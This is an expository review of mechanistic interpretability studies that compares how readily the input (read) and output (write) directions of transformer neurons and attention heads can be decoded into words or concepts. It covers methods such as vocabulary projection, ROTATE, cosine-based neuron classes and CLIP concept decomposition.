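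In a smaller experiment, Dar and colleagues trained the top three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then subtracted the old weights from the new and projected the changes onto the vocabulary. For each layer, they sampled the changes to four keys (input vectors) and four values (output vectors) and looked for words that express sentiment about films. They found such words in all 12 changes to keys and in none of the 12 changes to values. One key had shifted along a direction whose top tokens included "amazing", "wonderful" and "enjoyable". In attention, the changes to the query, key and value weights often contained sentiment words too, but none of the 12 sampled changes to the output weights did.

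This is the cleanest comparison among the early studies because it applied the same test and the same dictionary to both sides, and a 12 to 0 result is unlikely to be chance. Dar and colleagues called the result curious and left it unexplained. It likely arises from how training updates the two vectors. Each training step changes a read vector by adding multiples of the stream vectors that the neuron has just read, and in film reviews those carry words about films. It changes a write vector by adding multiples of the error signal that comes back from the output. In this experiment, a new classifier replaced the unembedding. Such classifiers normally start from random numbers, so the error signal would at first point in directions that match no words. The classifier's own weights also change by adding stream vectors, and Dar and colleagues found that these changes do translate into words such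 as "lame" and "mediocre". If this explanation is right, the result reflects training with a new classifier more than a general difference between read and write vectors.

### Separating the concepts in one neuron

A neuron vector's token list may look meaningless because the vector has no connection to words, or because it mixes several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for splitting mixed vectors into directions that each concern a few related tokens. It works on both read and write vectors.

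ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a statistic that measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. If z is the score that a direction gives to a token, μ the mean score over the vocabulary and σ the standard deviation, then

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of zero. If 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 instead score 10 standard deviations above the mean, the kurtosis rises to about 4. A direction that strongly affects a small group of tokens and barely affects the rest therefore has high kurtosis.

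To check that high kurtosis goes with a single concept, Avrahamy and colleagues used write vectors that earlier researchers had identified in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B as each standing for one concept. The median such vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. The check is partly circular, since clean token lists are part of what distinguishes those vectors. But the lists aren't the only evidence that the vectors stand for concepts, because removing the vectors also makes the models worse at producing knowledge about those concepts.

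The method takes a vector a, which can be a neuron's gate, input or output vector, and proceeds as follows.

1. It picks a random vector h and reflects a in the plane perpendicular to h, which gives v = a − 2 (h · a / h · h) h.
2. It adjusts h step by step to minimise the loss 1 − cos(a, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v), where λ sets how much kurtosis counts.
3. It keeps the resulting v, which the paper calls a vocabulary channel, and masks the tokens with the most extreme scores so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
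4. It starts again from a new random h, 50 times in all.

The kurtosis term in the loss rewards directions with a few extreme tokens, while the cosine term penalises directions far from the neuron's own vector. Without the cosine term, the search could settle on any sharp cluster of tokens, whichever neuron it started from. A single reflection preserves a vector's length and can turn it into any other vector of that length. This is probably why using two reflections, which together make a true rotation, brought no improvement.

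The masking matters more. Without it, 20 runs on the same neuron mostly found the same direction and together accounted for only 19% of the vector's length, compared with 78% when masking was used. The channels are also fairly stable. When Avrahamy and colleagues repeated the procedure from different random starts, the matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

In a sample of 20 gate vectors from Gemma-2-2B, the top tokens of a ROTATE channel had a median rank of 122,302 in the original vector's list of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that ordinary projection never reaches. But randomly chosen tokens would also rank near the middle of the list on average, so the method could be picking up clusters that exist in the unembedding whatever the neuron does. The token lists can't rule this out, so the case for ROTATE depends largely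 on whether its channels predict the neuron's behavior.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has channels that are easy to interpret. In a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817", the gate vector's channel for "until" opens the gate. The input vector also has a channel for "until", but its product with the residual stream is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. Three of the output vector's channels have their meaningful words at the negative end: "wasn't" and "didn't", "until" in several languages, and "wait". Subtracting the vector therefore makes these words more likely. On computer code with minus signs and comparisons, the activation is positive, and the neuron promotes "negative", "positive" and dashes. Looking only at the tokens that the output vector raises would miss the neuron's promotion of "until" and the other words at the negative end.

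### Testing the gate vectors

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model. They used the gate vector for the read side because the gate's activation is mostly positive and so easier to analyse than the input vector's.

A language model wrote a short description of each channel. A second prompt used the description to generate 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 unrelated ones. The researchers ran all 80 through the model being studied and recorded the neuron's highest activation in each. A channel counted as faithful if the sentences based on its description activated the neuron significantly more than the unrelated ones. In a separate matching test, a judge model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to choose the matching channel description from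 five, four of which came from other neurons.

For comparison, they took the 15 sparse autoencoder features that best matched each gate vector and described those features in two slightly different ways.

| Model and layer | Faithful, ROTATE | Faithful, sparse autoencoders | Faithful, random | Matching test, ROTATE (chance 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
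| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The random baseline passes 17–25% of channels, although a test at the 5% level should pass only about 5% if the descriptions had no effect. Apparently, sentences written to fit almost any theme activate neurons more than unrelated sentences do. ROTATE's channels still pass about two to three times as often as the baseline, so they are more than clusters taken from the unembedding. In Gemma, however, more than half of them fail.

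ROTATE finds its channels without running the model, but the language model that described them was given each channel's top activating texts as well as its top 50 tokens. The scores, including the 0.71, therefore don't measure the token lists by themselves. The comparison between methods is still fair, because one of the two sparse autoencoder baselines used the same kind of description.

In a smaller comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues took the token lists that plain projection gives for 20 Gemma gate vectors, split each list into successive groups of 50 tokens, and described and tested each group like a channel. Only 10% of the groups were faithful, and the judge picked the right description 4% of the time, well below chance. ROTATE can find concepts in the same vectors, so an unreadable token list is weak evidence that a read vector has no meaning. No equivalent test exists for the output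 vectors, whose plain token lists might be just as poor.

The gate and input channels together also describe neurons better than activating texts do. For 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions into one description of what activates the neuron and compared it with descriptions from an elaborate method based on activating texts. A judge model saw an activating text and chose the better explanation. ROTATE's description won 63–69% of the comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. Its lead over a simpler method, which combined activating texts with plain token lists, was also largest on texts below the strongest activations, and the two were nearly tied on the top-ranked texts. This is a reason to be careful with the 2020 results for keys, which came from only the top 25 texts and may leave out much of what a neuron responds to less strongly.

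### Testing the output vectors

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the output vectors differently, using Patchscopes, a technique that decodes a vector by inserting it into a running model. They gave the model a prompt that repeats each word ("cat" then "cat", "hello" then "hello") and ends in a placeholder. Before the first layer, they replaced the placeholder's vector with the neuron's output vector, scaled up to about the length of a token embedding. The model then tended to produce words that the vector encodes.

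They did this with the full output vector and again after removing one channel from it, and counted how many of the generated tokens belonged to that channel's top 50. Removing a channel reduced the number of its own tokens by 87–90% on average in the four layers. Removing a different channel from the same neuron increased it by 14–24%, presumably because there was less competition. In neuron 9005, removing the channel for "wasn't" and "didn't" reduced its tokens' share of the output from about 18% to about 2%.

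The channels of an output vector are thus largely separate, and each carries words that people can name. But the test partly guarantees its own result, especially in Gemma. At the bottom of the model, a token's vector is its embedding, and Gemma uses the same matrix for its unembedding. The same matrix therefore defines both a channel's top tokens and the embeddings that the inserted vector has to match, so removing the part that matches those tokens will make the model produce fewer of them. Llama keeps the two matrices separate, so the drop is more informative there. The test doesn't show, for either model, what happens when the neuron writes its vector where it normally would, such as in layer 18. The increases after removing another channel also vary widely, with standard deviations of 55–60 percentage points.

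These results can't be ranked against those for the gate vectors. The 0.71 for Llama's gate vectors is the share of channels whose descriptions pass a statistical test, whereas the 90% is a fall in the number of particular tokens after an edit. The output side has no random baseline or comparison with sparse autoencoders, and nobody checked its written descriptions. The output channels arguably passed an easier test, but they were also never scored for faithfulness, so the lack of a score isn't evidence against them.

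The closest match on the read side is another removal experiment. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each activating text to the gate channel that lined up best with it. Removing that channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing another left it almost unchanged. Some drop was also guaranteed here, because they selected the channel for lining up with the text. The small effect of removing other channels is more informative. Both kinds of vector, then, contain separable parts with recognisable words, and on this evidence neither carries more decodable meaning than the other.

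Some of the difference in how the read and write sides are tested is hard to avoid. A given text activates only some of a neuron's gate channels, so texts can be matched to channels. But the neuron adds all its output channels to the stream at once, so texts can't be matched to individual output channels in the same way. A fairer test would add one output channel to the stream at the neuron's own layer and ask a judge to pick the channel's description based on how the model's text changes. This would give the write side a matching score with a known chance level, like the one in the table.

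### The choice of layers

Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where they expected the vocabulary to be a suitable dictionary. Gemma ties its embedding and unembedding, so they expected this to hold even in early layers and used layers 4 and 18. Llama doesn't tie them, so they used layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream has come to resemble the unembedding's directions. This choice is sensible for showing that the method can work, but it probably makes the main figures better than a random choice of layers would.

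Their appendix lets us check this for the gate vectors. In Llama, the share of faithful channels was 0.50 in layer 4, 0.49 in layer 8, 0.71 in layer 18 and 0.58 in layer 22. In Gemma, it stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 across the five layers tested, from 2 to 24. This difference would be expected if the dictionary matters, since depth should make less difference when embedding and unembedding are the same. But two models are too few to be sure, and Llama's early layers still scored about twice the random baseline of 0.20–0.25. The activating texts may have helped there, because they don't depend on any dictionary. The matching test was more sensitive to the choice of layer. In Gemma, accuracy was 56% and 60% in the two selected layers and between 37% and 44% in the other three.

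Even in the best layers, ROTATE can find only concepts that line up with words. Other researchers have found neurons that track a token's position or regulate the model's confidence, and these may work in directions that barely line up with any word. This limit could affect either the input or the output vector. A neuron can read a position and write a word, or read a likely next word and write something that only lowers the model's confidence.

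For the output vectors there is no layer-by-layer test of this kind, only kurtosis. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis of the output vectors was near zero before training, rose sharply early on, and was finally highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the last layers. Models from other families show a similar pattern by layer. Avrahamy and colleagues give no such figures for gate or input vectors, although kurtosis is the closest thing in their study to a single test for both sides, since it requires no texts, descriptions or judge. The calculation would take little compute, but in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the gate and input vectors would also need to be compared with the embedding matrix, at least in the early layers.

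## How far a neuron's output direction differs from its input direction

If every neuron wrote along the direction it read, any dictionary would give its read and write vectors the same token list, and neither could seem easier to decode unless they were tested differently. Dar and colleagues found that the read and write vectors of a GPT-2 neuron share more top tokens than chance would predict. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions align without using a vocabulary.

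Suppose a read vector r and a write vector w both have length 1, and their cosine is c. Then

w = c r + √(1 − c²) n

where n is a direction perpendicular to r. Vocabulary projection is a multiplication, so the token scores of w are the same mixture of the scores of r and n. At a cosine of 0.5, r has a weight of 0.5 and n has a weight of 0.87, so n can easily dominate w's token list. Even at 0.8, n still has a weight of 0.6. Unless the cosine is close to 1 or −1, one vector can be much clearer than the other.

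### Six kinds of gated neuron

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the gate, input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 open models. The models have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The calculation uses only the weights and takes less than a minute per model.

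They counted two vectors as similar if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and as unrelated otherwise, which gives six classes of neuron. Their running example is a residual stream that points towards "review" as the next token. In the table, "verb" stands for a direction present when the model predicts a verb next.

| Class | Gate vector | Input vector | Output vector | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
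| Enrichment | review | review | review | Adds more "review" when "review" is present |
| Depletion | review | review | minus review | Removes "review" when it is present |
| Conditional enrichment | verb | review | review | If a verb is likely, strengthens the stream's leaning for or against "review" |
| Conditional depletion | verb | review | minus review | If a verb is likely, weakens that leaning |
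| Proportional change | review | verb | review | If "review" is present, adds to it when a verb is likely and subtracts from it when a verb is unlikely |
| Orthogonal output | review | verb | something else | Writes a direction that it doesn't read |

Reversing both the input and output vectors leaves a neuron's behavior unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The sign of the input–output cosine is meaningful because it stays the same under this reversal. The sign of the gate–output cosine flips, so it means nothing by itself.

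### What the 12 models have in common

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read. The share rises to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons do conditional enrichment. In OLMo-7B, about 45% of the 352,256 neurons write along a direction they read, and 35% of all neurons do conditional enrichment. Unconditional enrichment and depletion are rare in OLMo-7B, with 260 and 847 neurons respectively.

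The median input–output cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers of all 12 models. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that early neurons add information related to what they read, while late ones remove information the prediction no longer needs. They haven't yet tested this by switching neurons off. The details differ between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer do conditional enrichment. The share then falls to almost zero before rising to about 25% in layers 11 to 17.

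The cutoff of 0.5 makes the classes look more distinct than they are. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, like OLMo-7B's, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.4 writes something related to what it reads, even though it falls below the cutoff. In the plots of individual neurons, many with "orthogonal output" belong to clusters centred above or below zero. Cosines close to 1 are almost absent. Most neurons seem to write something related to what they read without copying it, as a neuron might if it read "Ireland" and wrote "Dublin". One side could therefore be more decodable than the other.

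The similarity also depends on which read vector one compares with the output vector. In a conditional enrichment neuron, the output vector resembles the input vector but not the gate vector, and the typical gate–output cosine is fairly close to zero in all 12 models. Avrahamy and colleagues used gate vectors for the read side of their tests, on chat versions of two of these models, so their read and write results mostly describe directions with little in common.

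*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason to pay attention to the gate. When the gate is open, a neuron's activation is roughly (g · x)(u · x), where g is the gate vector, u the input vector and x the stream. The change to x that raises the activation fastest is then along

(u · x) g + (g · x) u

In 300 neurons sampled from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the input direction each neuron was most sensitive to lay mostly along its gate vector whenever the neuron was strongly active. If the 12 models behave similarly, the input–output cosine overstates how closely a strongly active neuron's output direction matches the input direction it is most sensitive to.

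### One concept in two read vectors

The gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, but Gerstner and Schütze point out that two perpendicular vectors can both match the same concept. They call this "double checking". In their two-dimensional example, the read vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concept (1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.71 with each.

Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If both read vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a positive activation wherever the first coordinate is positive, including at (1, −5), which points away from the concept. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates have to be positive, which halves the region of positive activation.

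Projecting each read vector separately also makes the read side of gated models look less meaningful than it is. Suppose this neuron's output vector points exactly along the concept. The output vector then has a cosine of 1 with the concept, while each read vector has a cosine of only 0.71, although the neuron reads and writes the same thing. In a real model, the rest of each read vector would also bring in other tokens, which could push the concept further down the list. Adding the two read vectors before projecting them solves the problem here, since (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), but in real neurons one would first have to choose the sign of the input vector.

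It's unclear how big this disadvantage is, because Gerstner and Schütze identified double checking in individual neurons but didn't count how often it occurs. We can't infer its frequency from the near-zero cosines, since two vectors that read unrelated concepts would also be nearly perpendicular.

### Six neurons with clear outputs

Gerstner and Schütze examined one OLMo-7B neuron from each class to see whether the classes match what neurons do. For each neuron, they looked at each vector's top tokens through the unembedding and at the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, positively or negatively.

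| Class | Main word in the output vector | Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine | Gate–input cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | review | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Conditional enrichment | well | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Depletion | again (negative end) | −0.85 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| Conditional depletion | these | −0.58 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proportional change | when (negative end) | −0.42 | 0.58 | −0.45 |
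| Orthogonal output | there | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.03 |

These neurons can't be used to tell whether input or output directions are more decodable, because Gerstner and Schütze chose them for output vectors that strongly affect a small set of tokens. All six are also in the last four layers, where the unembedding is best suited to the residual stream. They are more useful for checking whether the cosine between a neuron's input and output directions is very informative about meaning.

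A neuron's input and output often have related meanings even when their directions differ. The last neuron in the table has an input–output cosine of almost zero, yet it reads "here" and "therein" and writes "there". The conditional depletion neuron reads words such as "today" and "nowadays" and promotes "these", probably because of the phrase "these days". Going by its cosines, this neuron works against a direction it reads, but a person would more likely say that it completes a phrase.

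The depletion neuron has the strongest input–output cosine of the six and is the hardest to understand. It should remove "again" from the residual stream. But after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate is slightly negative. The Swish function then outputs a small negative number instead of zero, so the neuron adds "again" instead of removing it.

Gerstner and Schütze also looked less systematically at other OLMo-7B neurons, many of which they noticed because they activated strongly on a particular name. One in layer 4 activates on "Ireland". Decoded through the unembedding, its gate vector is clearly about Ireland and the Celtic nations, while its input vector has "Irish" and "Dublin" among many other words, and its output vector has "UK" and "London" at the negative end. Decoded through the embedding, all three vectors have "Ireland" among their top tokens,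 so the gate vector's apparent advantage in this neuron depends on which matrix is used. Another neuron, in layer 29, reads "YouTube" with both read vectors, then makes "YouTube" less likely and "views" and "channels" more likely. It belongs to the orthogonal output class, yet what it reads and what it writes are both easy to name.

### Whole subspaces in a small transformer

One can also compare everything a layer reads with everything it writes. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, did this for a one-layer transformer that they trained to add two numbers modulo 97. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ungated neurons.

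The 11 strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, taken on the side facing the residual stream, span an 11-dimensional subspace. To compare two subspaces, the method finds the best-matching pair of directions, one from each, then the best-matching pair perpendicular to those, and so on until it has 11 pairs. The score is the average cosine between paired directions. It would be 1 for identical subspaces and averaged 0.248 for random ones, the baseline for every comparison in the table.

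| Subspaces compared | Score in 14 runs that learned the rule | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention write and MLP read | 0.923 | 0.248 |
| MLP write and unembedding read | 0.885 | 0.248 |
| MLP read and MLP write | 0.330 | 0.248 |
| MLP read and main embedding frequencies | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| MLP write and main embedding frequencies | 0.254 | 0.248 |

In this model, the MLP reads from almost exactly the subspace that attention writes to, and the unembedding reads from almost exactly the subspace that the MLP writes to. The MLP's own read and write subspaces are barely closer to each other than random subspaces are. Since attention's write directions and the MLP's read directions are nearly the same, they must be about equally decodable with a shared dictionary. The larger contrast is between the stream before and after the MLP.

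The last two rows compare the MLP with the interpretable directions of the embedding, which represents numbers mainly as waves of a few frequencies. Neither the MLP's input directions nor its output directions line up with those embedding directions better than chance. A single attention layer is enough to make the embedding of little use for interpreting either side of the MLP.

The close match between attention and the MLP doesn't depend on learning the rule, since it also scored between 0.839 and 0.947 in runs that only memorised their training examples. The low match within the MLP may be less general, because the MLP in this one-layer model has to turn its input into an answer immediately, whereas an early MLP in a language model can add a little to a concept that later layers develop further.

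A new direction also doesn't have to carry new information. Oskin (2026) reports in *Through the Looking Glass* that about three quarters of what a transformer layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what it received. A linear function can turn a vector in a completely different direction while preserving its content. Oskin also measured how strongly components in the middle layers of a GPT-2-sized model connect to the later components that read them. Scoring the writing component through the unembedding and the reading component through its own layer's token vectors gave a correlation of −0.02, which would suggest no connection. Using the reading component's token vectors for both raised it to 0.28.

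### GPT-2, OPT and GPT-J

The move from enrichment to depletion doesn't hold for all transformers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, calculated input–output cosines for GPT-2 models, which have no gates. In these models, the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) studied OPT, an older family of models from Meta, and found neurons that detect a particular token and then suppress it. Some of these are also in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze attribute the difference to gating, which is plausible, but GPT-2 and OPT also differ from the newer models in size and training data.

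Gurnee and colleagues also found that 1–5% of neurons activate on the same inputs in models trained from different random starts. These neurons usually have clear interpretations, and their input–output cosines tend to be high for their layer. Studies that select the clearest neurons may therefore select ones whose input and output directions are unusually similar.

In the MIT master's thesis *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) compared every write direction with every read direction in GPT-2 and the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The best matches were usually in the same layer, and often in the same neuron, though Kearney had expected write directions to match the read directions of the next few layers. Kearney called a neuron a "preserve" neuron if its two directions agreed and an "erase" neuron if they opposed each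 other. The thesis presents the GPT-J results only as plots, without a share or an average to compare with the 12 gated models.

The thesis also tests GPT-2's read and write directions for meaning in the same way, which is rare in this literature. Kearney chose 12 linguistic concepts, such as whether a token is a plural noun, an adverb or a repeat of an earlier token, and took 10,000 labelled examples of each, half of them positive. He then measured how accurately the dot product of the residual stream with a single direction separated positive from negative examples. Each layer has two scores, the accuracy of its best read direction and the accuracy of its best write direction. A layer has the same number of each, so neither side has more chances to succeed. Guessing would give 50%.

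In the residual stream entering the MLP, the best read direction was more accurate than the best write direction in 126 of the 144 combinations of concept and layer, and less accurate in 7. Average accuracy was 74% for the best read directions and 70% for the best write directions. This clear lead for the read side doesn't depend on the unembedding. Kearney says the model is GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, but the tables cover only 12.

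However, the read directions were trained to read this vector. Kearney ran the same test on what the MLP adds to the stream, which should suit the write directions better. The averages were almost equal, at 63% for both. In the first layer, the write directions scored much higher for some concepts, such as plural nouns (91% against 71%). The read directions' advantage is therefore mostly limited to the stream they take as input.

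## What attention heads look for and what they add

Kearney's thesis compared the read and write sides of MLP neurons in GPT-2. The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two sides for attention heads comes from an image model. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) decoded the read and write directions of the same OV matrices, using the same method and dictionary for both.

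### One test for both sides in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are small patches of the picture, plus one summary token. After the last layer, a projection matrix turns the summary token's residual stream vector into the vector that CLIP compares with text. The same matrix can map any direction in the residual stream into the space of text vectors, where one can look for nearby words and phrases. It therefore does a similar job to an unembedding, which the image encoder lacks.

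Gentile and colleagues mainly studied an open version called ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers (numbered 0 to 23) with 16 heads each. Every head's OV matrix has 64 pairs of singular directions. Listing the concepts closest to a direction can miss a combined meaning, since a direction for a red apple might come out as just "apple". They therefore rebuild each direction from several concepts:

1. They pass the direction through the final normalisation and projection and subtract the average image vector. They also subtract the average text vector from every concept, because CLIP otherwise keeps pictures and captions in separate regions of the shared space.
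2. From ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million words and phrases, they pick the concept closest to the direction.
3. They find the non-negative weights with which the chosen concepts best add up to the direction, and calculate the remainder that the concepts leave unexplained.
4. They pick another concept and return to step 3, typically stopping at five concepts.

In step 4, each candidate concept gets the score

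match with the remainder + λ × average similarity to the concepts already chosen

Suppose the first concept is "red", and the best candidates for the second are "hiking", which matches the remainder at 0.20, and "scarlet", at 0.18. If their similarities to "red" are 0.1 and 0.7 and λ is 0.3, "hiking" scores 0.23 and "scarlet" scores 0.39. The similarity term makes the list slightly less accurate but easier for a person to understand.

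Gentile and colleagues then scored the results for fidelity and coherence. To measure fidelity, they translated the weighted sum of concepts back into the residual stream and took its cosine similarity with the original direction. To measure coherence, they asked GPT-5-mini to rate how well the concepts fit together, from 1 to 5. On both the read and the write side, their method balanced the two better than the alternatives did. Taking the closest concepts gave coherent lists with low fidelity, while dropping the coherence term gave accurate sums of unrelated concepts.

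In the last layer, the read directions consistently had lower fidelity than the write directions. Gentile and colleagues call the gap slight and plot the scores but don't list them. They mention no difference in coherence.

### Two explanations for the gap

They attribute the gap to the final projection. A write direction in the last layer has only one MLP between it and the end of the stream, whereas a read direction acts on the stream as it is after the previous layer. The projection probably suits the read direction less well, and translating the concepts back into the stream adds further error.

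This is plausible, but the gap would look the same if the heads read more things that have no good name. Scores from a single late layer can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict lower fidelity on the read side. Scores from other layers are of limited help. For write directions, fidelity and coherence both rise from layer 20 to layer 23, as expected if the projection suits later layers better. But Gentile and colleagues point out that earlier layers also tend to handle simpler visual features, while ConceptNet consists mostly of high-level concepts. The lower scores in earlier layers therefore reflect both a worse dictionary and content that is harder to name.

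A better check would compare the read directions of layer 23 with the write directions of layer 22. Only one MLP separates them, so they should score about the same if the projection fully explains the gap. Gentile and colleagues scored both sets but didn't make this comparison. One could also fit a separate translation for each layer and see whether the gap remains.

The read side has another disadvantage, which they don't discuss. The final projection receives only the summary token, but heads also read from the image patches. In the last layer, what a head writes affects the output only at the summary token, so its write directions are the kind of vector the projection handles, while its read directions also have to work on patches. Because of both disadvantages, a slightly lower score is weak evidence that the read side carries less meaning.

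### Yellow in, blue out

In the individual pairs, both sides have content that people can name. The table gives Gentile and colleagues' summaries of the five strongest pairs in two heads of the last layer.

| Pair | Head 8, read | Head 8, write | Head 0, read | Head 0, write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | red | clothing | wax and similar |
| 2 | orange | purple | metal | leather |
| 3 | yellow | blue | food | leather |
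| 4 | light green | orange | plastic | steel and drink |
| 5 | brown | yellow-blue | glass | paper |

The lists are messier than their summaries. For example, the concept with the largest weight in the "yellowish" list is "ground zeroes". Still, head 8 clearly deals with colours and head 0 mostly with materials, on both sides.

The two directions in a pair share a theme but usually represent different things. Head 8 does not necessarily turn yellow into blue, because the method allows only positive weights and so describes only one end of each direction. If the opposite end was blue for the third read direction and yellow for the write direction, the head would subtract whichever of the two colours it read.

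Gentile and colleagues also replaced the last layer's singular directions with versions rebuilt from the concepts, and CLIP classified images almost as accurately as before. This suggests the concepts capture most of what matters for the task. However, this test focused on the write directions, and they don't report a matching one for the read directions.

### Holidays and pumpkins

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) interprets language model heads through the texts that activate their singular directions, without needing a vocabulary dictionary. Its main example is Llama 3.2-1B, a small Meta model with 512 heads. Each head reads from the residual stream through its query, key and value directions and writes to it through its output directions.

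They took the three strongest pairs from each matrix and treated the two ends of every direction separately. After running the model on 5 million tokens of text, they gave a language model the 16 examples that activated a direction most strongly and asked for a description. They then tested how well the description distinguished 8 activating examples from 20 random ones that didn't activate the direction. The score is F1, which combines the share of selected examples that are activating with the share of activating examples that are selected, and has a maximum of 1.

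Head 25 in layer 11 has unusually clear descriptions.

| Read direction | Description, shortened | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday pair, query side | festivals, particularly Christmas | 0.96 |
| Holiday pair, key side | months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| First value direction | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| Second value direction | pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |
| Place pair, query side | "from" followed by a place | 0.85 |
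| Place pair, key side | "Inc", file extensions, abbreviations such as NY | 0.67 |

Suppose a text mentions Halloween and, later, a pumpkin. The stream at "pumpkin" matches the query side of the holiday pair, and the stream at "Halloween" matches the key side. The product of the two responses raises the attention score, so the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". The value directions then respond to the stream at "Halloween", and the head adds a vector at "pumpkin". Cho and colleagues interpret this as changing the representation from an ordinary vegetable to a Halloween pumpkin.

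Setting the strength of the holiday pair to zero weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin". This is good causal evidence that the pair contributes to the behaviour in the descriptions. But the edit removes the query and key directions together, so it can't show which matters more or which is easier to interpret. It also leaves the OV matrix unchanged, and the result concerns where the head attends, not what the model then predicts.

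The write side gets much less attention. Cho and colleagues' count of directions includes the output directions, 12,288 candidates in all, but every example they show is a read direction. They discuss the F1 scores of all the directions together and don't compare read with write. Their reason for concentrating on the value directions is that these determine how much the head adds. If vᵢ and oᵢ are a head's value and output directions, ωᵢ their strengths and x the stream vector at the attended word, then the length of the added vector, before the attention share scales it, is

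√(ω₁² (v₁ · x)² + ω₂² (v₂ · x)² + …)

The output directions drop out because they are perpendicular and have length 1, but they still determine what the head adds. The value directions show that head 25 reads Halloween, but showing that it also writes Halloween requires decoding the output directions. In CLIP's head 8, assuming that the head writes what it reads would predict the wrong colours.

Activating texts wouldn't fully solve this either, because the claim about pumpkins concerns the effect of adding an output direction.

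### High scores for random directions

Cho and colleagues warn that a high F1 score doesn't prove a direction is worth interpreting, since earlier studies found that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Among 5 million tokens, some word will happen to lie closest to any given direction, and its occurrences could fill most of the top 16 examples. A description such as "the word 'he'" would then score well even if no head uses the direction.

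The paper's baseline of 0.143 doesn't address this problem, because it is given as the F1 score of random prediction on the examples, not the score of descriptions for random directions. It also looks too low. With 8 correct examples out of 28, choosing each example by a coin toss gives an F1 of about 0.36, and choosing all of them gives 0.44. The scores for head 25 are well above these, but a middling score elsewhere may mean very little.

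Many of the singular directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may do something too abstract to describe from the literal text. So scores can be high for directions that no component uses and low for directions that matter. A fair comparison of the two sides would require scoring random directions alongside both, in the same layers.

In a test that didn't depend on descriptions, they also measured how much each of 800 words changed the model's answers to 150 questions. Specific names such as "Newton" tend to change the answers more than words such as "he". Words that changed the answers more also generally had larger dot products with heads' strongest read directions, especially on the key and value sides. The read directions therefore pick out something systematic about words, even when nobody can label the directions well.

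### A separate dictionary for each side

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, which found the heads for capital cities, still uses vocabulary projection. It translates the read side of an OV matrix into tokens with the embedding, and the write side with the unembedding. A head counts as implementing a relation if the correct answer is among its top output tokens for at least 15% of the word pairs.

They tested 20 relations in six models and compared the scores with what the heads wrote on real prompts. Both measures translate the output through the unembedding, so the comparison mainly tests the read side, where one measure uses a bare embedding and the other uses a real stream vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when each head could attend only to the word in question. It was 0.95 for copying names and 0.91 for turning verbs into the past tense,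 but only 0.44 for matching works to locations. For most of these relations, then, the embedding is a good substitute for what the heads read.

The substitute works less well when a head combines information from several words. When heads could attend freely, the correlation for naming a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, although the correlations for most relations changed much less. For names that the model splits into several tokens, which have no single embedding, the correlation was about as high as for single tokens or higher in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation.

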